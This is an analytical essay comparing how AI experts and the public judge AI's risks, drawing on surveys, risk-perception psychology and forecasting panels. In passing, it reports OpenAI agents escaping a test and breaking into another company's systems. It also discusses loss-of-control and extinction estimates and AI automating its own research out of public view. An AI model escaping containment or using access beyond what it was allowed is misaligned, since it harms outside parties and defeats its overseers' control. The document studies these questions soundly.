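| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 3 | −34 |
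| creates many jobs | 16 | −31 | 44 | −5 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 | 61 | 16 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 39 | −15 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | −59 | −33 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | −92 | −66 |

The public thought extinction, loss of control and loneliness were much more likely than the experts did. But the experts thought it much more likely that AI would favor some groups over others, and somewhat more likely that criminals would misuse it, so they were not more optimistic about every harm.

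The experts thought large job losses were slightly more likely than the public did, and large job gains far more likely. The second difference fits Pew's finding that American experts are less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall. On average, the experts rated losing many jobs as almost neutral, while the public rated it as clearly negative. The experts may have been picturing machines taking over dull work, or they may not have been thinking of their own jobs.

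Medicine is one of Pew's widest gaps, and separating diagnosis from treatment helps explain it. The German public was mildly positive about AI that diagnoses illness and mildly negative about AI that decides on treatment, while the experts liked both. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes a similar division across the whole list. Both groups generally approved of systems that support people, but the public was more likely to see a severe threat in systems that act on their own.

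Oddly, the public rated the destruction of humanity less negatively than the experts did, at −43 compared with −81. On the six-point scale, −43 falls between the second-worst and third-worst answers. Brauner and colleagues cite this statement in their text as one on which the public was more negative, but their table shows the reverse, as it does for AI dividing society and for AI treating humans as a threat. Careless reading by some people in the public sample is a likelier explanation than ordinary Germans minding extinction less than the experts do. The public sample came from a commercial panel and earned about one euro each, and the researchers had already dropped 254 of the original 1,354 for careless or incomplete answers.

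Careless answers would also distort the likelihood ratings. Random answers average out to zero, the middle of the scale, so they pull any group's average towards it. This may explain some of the difference on extinction, which both groups rated as unlikely. But random answers can't push an average past the middle, so the disagreements on loss of control and loneliness are probably real, because there the experts leaned towards "will not happen" and the public towards "will happen".

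The expert sample is a more serious problem. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, starting with their own professional networks, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 respondents left after data cleaning, 77 were from Germany and 93 were men. Half had five years of experience or less. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognized authorities; the other 62 chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so each expert average in the table above comes from about 25 people and could easily be off by 20 points. Chance alone could explain the 11-point gap on job losses, but not the 42-point gap on loss of control.

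The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, came out in April 2026, but the answers date from early 2023, as Petrova notes. That was shortly after ChatGPT's release, and both experts and the public have had reason to change their minds since.

### Different estimates or different weights?

Brauner and colleagues offer two explanations for the public's lower opinion of AI. People might see more risk and less benefit than experts do in the same scenario, or they might see the same risk and benefit but give the risk more weight. The difference matters for any attempt to change minds, because new facts could alter someone's estimate of a risk, but someone who cares more about safety could accept all the facts and still reject AI.

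The paper's regressions can separate the two. A regression finds the equation that best predicts one rating from others, and here the researchers predicted each person's value rating from that person's risk and benefit ratings. With the scale running from −1 to +1 instead of −100 to +100, the equations are:

- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

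The weight on risk is almost twice as large for the public. The abstract of the paper makes much of this, as does Petrova's summary. But it does not explain why the public's average value is lower. To see why, imagine a person who sees as much risk and as little benefit as the average member of the public, but weighs them as an expert would. The public's average risk was 0.347 and its average benefit −0.052, so the experts' equation gives

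−0.101 − (0.195 × 0.347) + (0.623 × −0.052) = −0.101 − 0.068 − 0.032 ≈ −0.20

The public's actual average was also −0.20. Weighing things like an expert makes no difference. The swap also works in the other direction, with the experts' averages (0.193 for risk and 0.153 for benefit) in the public's equation:

| Predicted value | With the experts' ratings | With the public's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
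| Experts' equation | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Public's equation | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Changing the ratings moves the result by 0.16 to 0.20, which is the whole gap, while changing the equation moves it by 0.04 at most. The public subtracts more for risk, but the experts start from a lower baseline (−0.101 against −0.036), and at the public's ratings these two differences almost cancel out. An appendix to the paper is consistent with this. When Brauner and colleagues compared statements rather than people, the weights on risk were nearly equal, at −0.483 for the experts and −0.504 for the public.

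The groups in this study disagree because they estimate risks and benefits differently, which seems to support the view that the public needs better information. Communications of the ACM cites a University College London survey which found that many AI researchers hold this view. They have a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they attribute its distrust to low AI literacy.

The different estimates could both be accurate, however, because Brauner and colleagues asked about risk "for yourself personally", and AI does not put everyone at the same risk. The median expert was 36 and worked in a growing field, while the median member of the public was 51. When Pew asked Americans whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 76 percent of experts expected to benefit, which is reasonable for people who make a living from AI. Learning how language models work wouldn't give a 51-year-old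 bookkeeper the same prospects. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM that people in the United Kingdom hold nuanced views about AI that don't depend on knowing the technical details.

The equations also can't show what causes what. People gave all these ratings one after another, and someone who already dislikes AI may rate every statement as risky and useless. The dislike would then be causing the estimates, and correcting them might not change the person's judgment.

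### Disagreement among the experts

Experts don't necessarily dismiss the idea that AI could destroy humanity, though those in Brauner's study put it near the bottom of the likelihood scale. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

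A mean that far above the median shows how divided the field is. Half of these researchers answered 5 percent or less, so for the mean to reach 16.2 percent, the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent. Grace and colleagues also asked the question in other ways, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

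These results don't contradict the German ones, because the same opinion can seem reassuring in one survey and alarming in another. A person who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent would reasonably tick "will not happen" on a six-point scale, especially if the scale covers only the next ten years. But a 5 percent chance of human extinction is an enormous risk by any ordinary standard, so it would be misleading to call someone who believes in it unworried.

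The comparison also depends on which members of the public are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the researchers with the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event began, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent, and its median was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. People who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are hardly typical of the public, so this doesn't show that lay people are ten times as fearful as experts. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, and the question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

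Researchers at leading AI companies and at universities disagree about how much AI could speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The interviews covered the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research, so that each generation builds a better one and progress speeds up sharply. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

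When Pew split the experts by employer, those at universities trusted the companies less, but in the interviews the academics were the ones who doubted the most dramatic scenario. Neither group is simply more worried than the other. A professor may think a company will misuse fairly ordinary software, while an engineer there trusts her colleagues but fears what the software could become. The interviews covered 25 people chosen for their prominence, so they can't show how common each attitude is, but they do show that not all industry experts are optimists.

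The interviewees' most common worries were that AI would concentrate power and that AI-assisted progress would speed up out of public view. Neither was among the dangers that ABC's pollsters listed for the public, although residents at data center hearings often complain about secrecy and powerful companies.

Pew finished surveying experts in October 2024. In 2026, staff and leaders of AI laboratories publicly called for slower development, including in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Some of the people best placed to know what the newest systems can do were asking for something close to what most Americans tell pollsters they want, which weakens any argument that only uninformed people would want AI to slow down.

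These calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence about what experts in general think. A letter is signed by people who agree with it, and nobody counts those who read it and declined to sign. An essay by a chief executive gives one person's view, and his company has a stake in how any slowdown would work. The calls also don't show that experts have turned against AI. Someone can expect the technology to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. A majority of the experts Pew surveyed were already worried in 2024 that regulation would be too weak.

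A better test would be to ask a similar group of experts Pew's questions again. The public's overall concern has barely changed since 2024, although the share expecting fewer jobs has risen from 64 to 71 percent. Rossi points out that the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, still relied on Pew's 2024 survey to compare experts with the public.

Newer studies of experts tend to address other questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts to prioritize AI's risks in a Delphi study, where panelists usually see a summary of one another's answers and can then revise their own. Such a panel can show which dangers experts put first after comparing answers, but it can't replace a repeat of Pew's survey, in which each expert answered alone and a random sample of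 the public answered the same questions.

If a repeat survey found that the experts' 15 percent had risen towards the public's 51 percent, the public would have been worried first, but not necessarily for reasons related to the evidence that changed the experts' minds.

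## Why do experts and lay people describe the same risk differently?

Psychologists began studying this question in the 1970s, when the technology in dispute was nuclear power. Car crashes killed far more Americans, yet many people felt that nuclear power was more dangerous. To find out why, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues published a method in 1978 called the psychometric model, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on the same set of qualities.

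### Dread and unfamiliarity

The 1978 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 83 Americans whom they recruited online, and kept the original wording as far as they could. They listed 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to handguns. Some participants ranked the list by the risk of dying, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. (Others did the same for benefits.) Everyone then rated each item on nine scales:

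| Quality | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | People take the risk voluntarily | The risk is involuntary |
| Timing | Death or injury comes at once | It comes later |
| Knowledge among those exposed | They know the risk precisely | They don't know it |
| Scientific knowledge | Science knows the risk precisely | Science doesn't know it |
| Control | Skill or care can't prevent harm | Skill or care can prevent it |
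| Newness | New | Old |
| Catastrophe | Kills people one at a time | Kills large numbers at once |
| Dread | People can think about it calmly | People dread it at a gut level |
| Severity | A mishap is certain not to be fatal | A mishap is certain to be fatal |

Many of these ratings are correlated. If people think a risk is voluntary, for instance, they usually also think it is well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for reducing such overlaps to a few underlying dimensions, produced two in 1978. Hazards high on the first, dread, seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening. Those high on the second, unfamiliarity, seem new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed to them.

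In 2013 people ranked the 30 hazards in nearly the same order as in 1978, and their ratings reflected the same two dimensions. Nuclear power's average risk rating was 64, below handguns (77) but above smoking (56) and motor vehicles (50). Dread had more influence than before, and it depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. If that holds for newer technologies, people should dread AI more when an employer forces it on them than when they choose to use a chatbot.

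The same research group compared experts with three groups of lay people in *Rating the Risks*, a paper from 1979. The League members and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items. The experts considered it much safer, and rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did. The experts' scores matched the best estimates of annual deaths so closely that they seem to have used "risk" to mean deaths per year. The lay groups' scores matched those estimates only moderately.

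Part of the disagreement was about what the word "risk" should cover, rather than how many people each hazard kills. The experts gave much the same answers as the lay groups on the nine scales, and nuclear power came out at or near the bad end of every one. But the experts didn't count those qualities when they scored risk. For the League and the students, ratings of dread and deadliness, together with their own guesses about deaths, predicted the risk scores almost perfectly.

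Experts and lay people also disagreed about facts. From people's answers, the researchers calculated how many deaths each person would expect from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. More than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, had concluded that the worst credible accident would quickly kill 3,300 people and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the next year. An expert who multiplies the deaths by the chance gets 3,300 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 0.0017 deaths a year from that accident, which hardly changes the total. Someone who pictures 100,000 deaths and doubts the odds will get a very different answer by the same method.

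Experts could take reassurance from the numbers for nuclear power, but multiplying the probability of AI's worst case by its death toll can make them more alarmed than the public. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If only a fifth of that 5 percent is the chance of extinction, the expected toll in a world of 8 billion people is 1 percent of 8 billion, or 80 million deaths.

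The psychometric scales also fit AI imperfectly. Several of them are about death, but AI harms such as layoffs and faked videos are rarely fatal. Brauner and colleagues drew on the model for their German survey but left out dread, choice and control, so their results can't show whether dread drives the fear of AI. AI is unlikely to score low on unfamiliarity, since it is new and even its developers can't fully explain how it works.

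### Feelings, outrage and group loyalty

People who like a technology tend to judge it both safer and more useful, and ratings of risk usually fall as ratings of benefit rise. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out that this is odd. Societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so among the things that remain, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Finucane and colleagues explain the pattern by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people derive both judgments from a general good or bad feeling about something.

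If people judge risks and benefits by feeling, they should rely on feeling more when they are hurried. To test this, researchers had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For nuclear power, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07. A second analysis, of each student's ratings across the items, found a smaller difference that was only borderline statistically significant.

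In another experiment, they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and people's judgments of both changed. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) repeated this with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The result mostly held up, although information that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that feelings are responsible. People may instead weigh the good against the bad and give that overall judgment whether they are asked about risks or benefits.

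Opinions about AI show the same link. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, Germans who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. A general feeling about AI could produce this pattern, but so could accurate answers from people whom AI affects differently.

If people judge AI's dangers by how they feel about AI, a few pleasant evenings with a chatbot could lower their estimates without changing the dangers themselves. Experts are susceptible too, since most people who choose to work on AI presumably like it.

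Peter Sandman, who advises companies and agencies on risk communication, distinguishes hazard from outrage. Hazard is the expected damage, such as the death rate, and outrage is everything else that upsets people about a risk. Sandman's *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) includes dread and unfamiliarity, but also whether a risk is coerced, unfair or controlled by others, whether the source of information is trustworthy, and whether the process responds to people's concerns. A data center that a council approved in secret would provoke outrage on most of these grounds, even if it never hurt anyone.

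People's concern is a poor guide to which hazards do the most damage. *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (Sandman, 1994) reports a correlation of about 0.2 between public concern and actual harm. Squared, that means differences in harm account for only about 4 percent of the differences in concern. This link is weaker than the moderate one in *Rating the Risks*, perhaps because a person can rate something as risky without being upset about it.

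In *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (1991), Sandman calls both the hazard and the public's outrage legitimate, and says that activists and the media amplify outrage but don't create it. He also says that outraged people pay little attention to data about the hazard. Outrage can therefore be fully justified without being evidence of danger. A company that lies about a harmless building will cause more outrage than one that is open and polite about a dangerous building. Nobody could calculate his formula as a sum, because deaths and broken promises have no common unit.

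People also tend to form beliefs about risk that match those of their social group, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators call cultural cognition. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Braman 2012), which Kahan co-wrote, tested this on climate change. The Americans who knew the most science were the most divided, the opposite of what we would expect if people disagreed because some of them couldn't follow the science. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over the wrong one, so she has more reason to agree with them than to be right. The Cultural Cognition Project reports the same pattern for nuclear power, but also that many risks never divide people this way.

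Public opinion on AI doesn't look much like opinion on climate change so far. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, but Democrats are more worried now, so neither party has held a settled position for long. If AI is becoming an issue like climate change, the gap between the parties should be widest among people who know the most about science.

### Lack of knowledge or different concerns?

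Sandman lists several traditional explanations for the gap between public concern and expert estimates, including that the public is irrational, that it is ignorant but teachable, and that sensational media or activists have manipulated it. Many AI researchers seem to hold the second view, known as the deficit model. If it is right, people should worry less about AI as they learn more about it.

The evidence is mixed on how knowledge of AI relates to people's views of its risks. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT thought AI was riskier. But they also cite work by Crockett and colleagues in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did, and a study by Novozhilova and colleagues that links trust to technical competence and familiarity. These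 findings may be compatible, because someone who learns to use a system may come to trust it for her own work and also see more clearly what other people could do with it.

Slovic and the sociologist Brian Wynne, both critics of the deficit model, argue that lay people often care about things that estimates of expected harm leave out, such as whether the people at risk agreed to it, whether they share in the benefits and how the institutions in charge have behaved. Imagine two villages, each next to a factory that will kill one resident per century on average. The first village voted for its factory and gets a share of the profits, while the second wasn't consulted and gets nothing. The expected harm is the same, but the second village has a complaint that the first does not, and teaching its residents more about the factory's chemicals wouldn't resolve it.

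Research on other hazards gives the critics some support. In 2007, Siegrist and colleagues compared 375 lay people with 46 experts on nanotechnology and, according to Brauner and colleagues, found that the gap reflected values as well as knowledge. Experts and lay people agree much more closely about hurricanes and cyclones, especially where these storms are common. The critics would expect this, because hurricanes don't raise concerns about who sells a hazard or approves it in secret. However, people who live with hurricanes also know a lot about them, so the deficit model predicts the same result.

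The two positions can each be right about a different part of the same person's view. A resident may have a sound complaint that nobody consulted her about a data center, and also a false belief about how much water it will use. Better information could correct the belief, but it would not address the complaint. Companies that answer every objection with more facts are treating her complaint as a misunderstanding. People who defend the complaint sometimes treat the false belief as part of it.

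### Doubts about the gap itself

All of these explanations assume that expertise makes people judge risk differently. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that compared the two groups and found little evidence that it does, or that experts' judgments were more accurate. None of the studies matched the experts and lay people on age, sex, education or background, all of which affect how people judge risk.

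*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from a later study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The computer experts were 93 percent male, compared with 63 percent of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88 percent of them were highly educated, compared with 41 percent of the lay people. Any of these differences could have made the two groups disagree, even if knowledge of computers had no effect.

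The 1979 comparison has a similar weakness. Two of its three lay groups, the League and the students, ranked nuclear power first, but the third, the Active Club, ranked it eighth. None of them were risk experts, so something other than expertise accounts for the seven-place difference.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe knew of only one earlier test of expert and lay accuracy, which had used 15 experts from a mix of fields. Their paper, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, compared how accurately insurance underwriters and university students judged life-threatening events. The underwriters did better, but Thomson and colleagues describe the differences as modest and note that both groups overestimated in similar ways.

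Thomson and colleagues then ran a comparison that met most of these objections. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees to rate the riskiness of 13 incidents from 0 to 100. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and flight school, although the trainees were about eleven years younger. The groups differed clearly on five incidents, all of which the trainees rated as riskier. For example, the trainees rated a lightning strike at 69 and the pilots rated it at 49. The pilots' ratings were also closer to how often the incidents really happen. But frequency is only part of risk, because a rare failure can be the deadliest. The pilots with more flying hours also tended to choose riskier options in imagined emergencies, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

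So expertise can improve people's judgment of risk, at least for experts who get good feedback. The pilots received a report on the causes of every accident. Thomson and colleagues cite Bolger and Wright's argument that experts judge well when a question resembles their daily work and they can learn from their mistakes, and that without either condition they may do no better than beginners. An AI engineer can find out within hours whether a new model fixes a piece of software. She gets no such feedback about AI's effect on employment over 20 years, and nobody can learn about human extinction from repeated experience. Her training should therefore help her more in describing what AI can do than in predicting its effects on society.

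Rowe and Wright's criticism also applies to the newer comparisons of AI experts with the public, since neither Pew nor Brauner and colleagues matched their groups. Sex seems to explain only a small part of the gap Pew found. But experts also differ from the public in income, education and how much they stand to gain from AI, and any of these could matter more than their knowledge of AI.

### How people describe AI in their own words

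Surveys make everyone answer in the researcher's terms, so interviews are better for learning how people frame AI's risks themselves. In 2024, Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts in the United States. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, people in both groups complained that AI is opaque, that companies develop it for profit and that it could worsen inequality. Both groups also wanted humans to oversee AI in areas such as healthcare, and both thought its lack of empathy made it hard to trust.

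These experts talked readily about fairness and profit when the question allowed it, so experts and lay people may frame risks differently partly because of the tasks experts perform. Someone whose job is to estimate a death rate will leave out consent, because it isn't part of a death rate, but she may still be angry when a data center goes up near her house. However, 45 interviews are too few to show how common any of these concerns is in either group.

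*Anticipating Impacts* (2023), by Kieslich and colleagues, uses another open method, scenario-writing, to explore what generative AI could do to the news. Scenarios can be stories about the future, which have to be plausible but are not predictions. The method is good for finding problems that no researcher thought to list. A person who writes about a faked video of a mayor has to decide who made it, whom it hurt and who could have stopped it, details that a rating from 1 to 7 would not reveal. But even if half the writers described faked videos, this would show only that such videos are easy to imagine.

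Experts often sort AI's dangers by their cause. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as fraud. Malfunction is when a system does something its makers did not intend, and loss of control is the extreme case. Systemic harm, such as mass job loss, comes from the spread of AI through society and can happen even if every system works as designed. These categories help in choosing a remedy. Limits on who can use a system may prevent fraud, but they won't protect a clerk's job if the employer is allowed to use it.

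Experts' risk categories are less useful for recording what lay people object to. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, an expert could classify this as a malfunction. Someone with no training might say that a rich company gambled with other people's computers without asking them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the expert is describing a fault in the test, while the lay person is objecting that the company had no right to take the risk.

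### Job loss in both frames

Suppose an insurance company employs 100 claims clerks, and AI lets 60 do the same work. The company dismisses the other 40. Elsewhere in the country, AI creates 45 jobs for electricians and programmers. An expert reporting AI's effect on employment subtracts the 40 lost jobs from the 45 new ones and finds a gain of five.

The clerks would describe it differently. Forty of them have lost their jobs, and few can become electricians. The 60 who remain have less power to bargain for raises because the company has shown that it can manage with fewer clerks. The company never asked the clerks whether they wanted the software or offered them a share of the savings.

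The clerks' account doesn't contradict the expert's five jobs. We can find out where the two sides really disagree by asking whether they would still disagree if both accepted the same figures.

| Disagreement | Would agreed figures settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the 45 new jobs will appear | Yes |
| Whether the dismissed clerks will find work, and at what pay | Yes |
| Whether wages will stagnate for the 60 who stay | Yes |
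| Whether a stranger's new job makes up for a clerk's lost one | No |
| Whether the clerks should have had a say | No |

The second and third rows are as factual as the first, though net employment leaves them out. Many economists measure pay and bargaining power. An expert who reports only the net figure has also made a value judgment, because subtracting losses from gains treats one person's new job as offsetting another's dismissal.

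The clerks can also confuse the two kinds of question. One of them might conclude from "nobody asked us" that "most jobs will be gone in ten years". The complaint may be entirely fair, but it isn't evidence for the forecast.

It can be hard to tell from survey answers whether experts and the public disagree about facts or values. In the German study, the dispute over loss of control seems to be mostly about facts, since both groups thought it would be about equally bad. The dispute over job loss looks like one about values, because only the public minded it much. But the experts also expected more new jobs, so part of that dispute may be about forecasts.

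## Does the public forecast AI progress better or worse than experts?

So far, Americans seem to predict AI progress worse than experts do. On most questions the public expects slower progress than experts do, and experts themselves have often underestimated it. This is some evidence against the idea that Americans dislike AI because they can see where it is going, since they should then predict its progress at least as well as experts.

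Most of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. About once a month, the institute asks the same questions of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

### How the panel works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). They looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. The 339 participants were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Most of the 60 superforecasters had finished in the top 2 percent of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a U.S. intelligence agency. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters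 and 1,022 members of the public.

The roughly 1,400 lay panelists are not very typical Americans. Most had already worked on the Institute's earlier studies through an online platform, some for weeks. Murphy's team recruited extra older Republicans and people with no more than a high school education, then weighted the answers to match the population on age, income, party and other traits. Even so, the panelists are unusually willing to spend weeks making forecasts.

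These panelists also seem to like AI more than most Americans do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 42 percent of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 17 percent of the public did, while Pew's experts were about as positive as LEAP's (57.5 percent). Different answer options may explain some of the 25-point difference between the lay samples, but LEAP's public panelists are probably more interested in AI than Americans in general, and perhaps better at forecasting its progress.

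Each survey has five or six questions, with precise rules for deciding the answers later. Respondents answer some with a probability and others with a number, such as a test score in 2030, usually giving low, middle and high estimates. The middle estimate is the number a person thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The group forecasts below are medians of these middle estimates.

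The Institute awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100 percent instead, she can expect 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The prizes work less well for distant events, since nobody can score a forecast about 2050 any time soon.

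Experts earn about $167 per survey and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it, while members of the public earn $8 and spend 29 minutes. Some of the difference between their forecasts could therefore come from effort rather than expertise.

Panelists also see current figures, which can pull their answers up or down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. When LEAP asked what share of U.S. work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it gave the current share as 2 percent. A later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4 percent. The experts predicted 18 percent and the public predicted 10 percent, and both groups might have given higher answers if they had seen the newer figure.

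### What each group expects

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time.

The table gives the medians for the two questions about this measure. It also includes two questions from Murphy and colleagues and two late-2025 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

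| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year that horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Driverless share of U.S. ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved U.S. drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
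| Year three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

The public's forecasts were not always the slowest. The public expected tiny, enormously valuable companies to appear sooner than the other groups did, and it expected more driverless rides than the superforecasters did. It also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of sales in 2027 than the experts did, but a smaller share by 2040.

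But the public generally expects less AI progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly means more progress. The public expected less progress in 71 percent of them and more in 21 percent, and the rest were too close to call. The two groups' forecasts still overlap a great deal. If we picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would predict faster progress about 58 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

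The type of expert made little difference. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed in 7.8 percent of comparisons, not much more than the 5 percent we would expect by chance.

### How the forecasts have turned out

On May 8, three days before the spring survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey question asks for the longest horizon by the end of the year, so the public's median forecast of 3 hours was already too low. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new record, and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it, with more than seven months left in the year.

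The three groups gave similar answers to that question, perhaps because they all started from the same record, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Their forecasts for 8-hour tasks differed much more. The public's two medians imply that AI will take more than ten years to progress from 3-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks, although the record had just doubled in a single update.

A simple extrapolation gives a much earlier date. In 2025 one panelist read METR's results as showing that time horizons grow four- to tenfold every year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Even at fourfold growth, a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach 8 hours in about eight months, or around January 2027. The trend could break, but it would have to slow considerably for any of the three medians to be right.

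Experts have underestimated AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those were about how well AI would do on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The experts gave the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts thought 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups expected too much from clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about every technology.

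The tournament's organizers also tested a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. That score covers all the subjects in the tournament, so the gap on AI alone could be smaller or larger. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends, so the public sample, which scored far lower, probably did not either.

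More recent forecasts have gone the same way. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. (A reader pointed out that this was five problems solved, only two more than earlier models had managed between them.)

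On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert predicted that the best AI score would reach 75 percent by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50 percent. Some of the more skeptical experts noted that AI could solve less than 10 percent of the hardest problems, which the question left out. But in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that hardest set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It has presumably also passed 75 percent on the easier problems that the question covered. If so, the experts' median forecast was about four years too late, and the public's was further off.

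Forecasters do not always guess too low. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, median forecasts for 2025 were about right on most tests but 20 points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Those forecasts covered only a year, and even that can be too long to predict accurately. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls that a prediction they made in January about time horizons was clearly too conservative by early March.

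### When people expect human-level AI

LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined strictly. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

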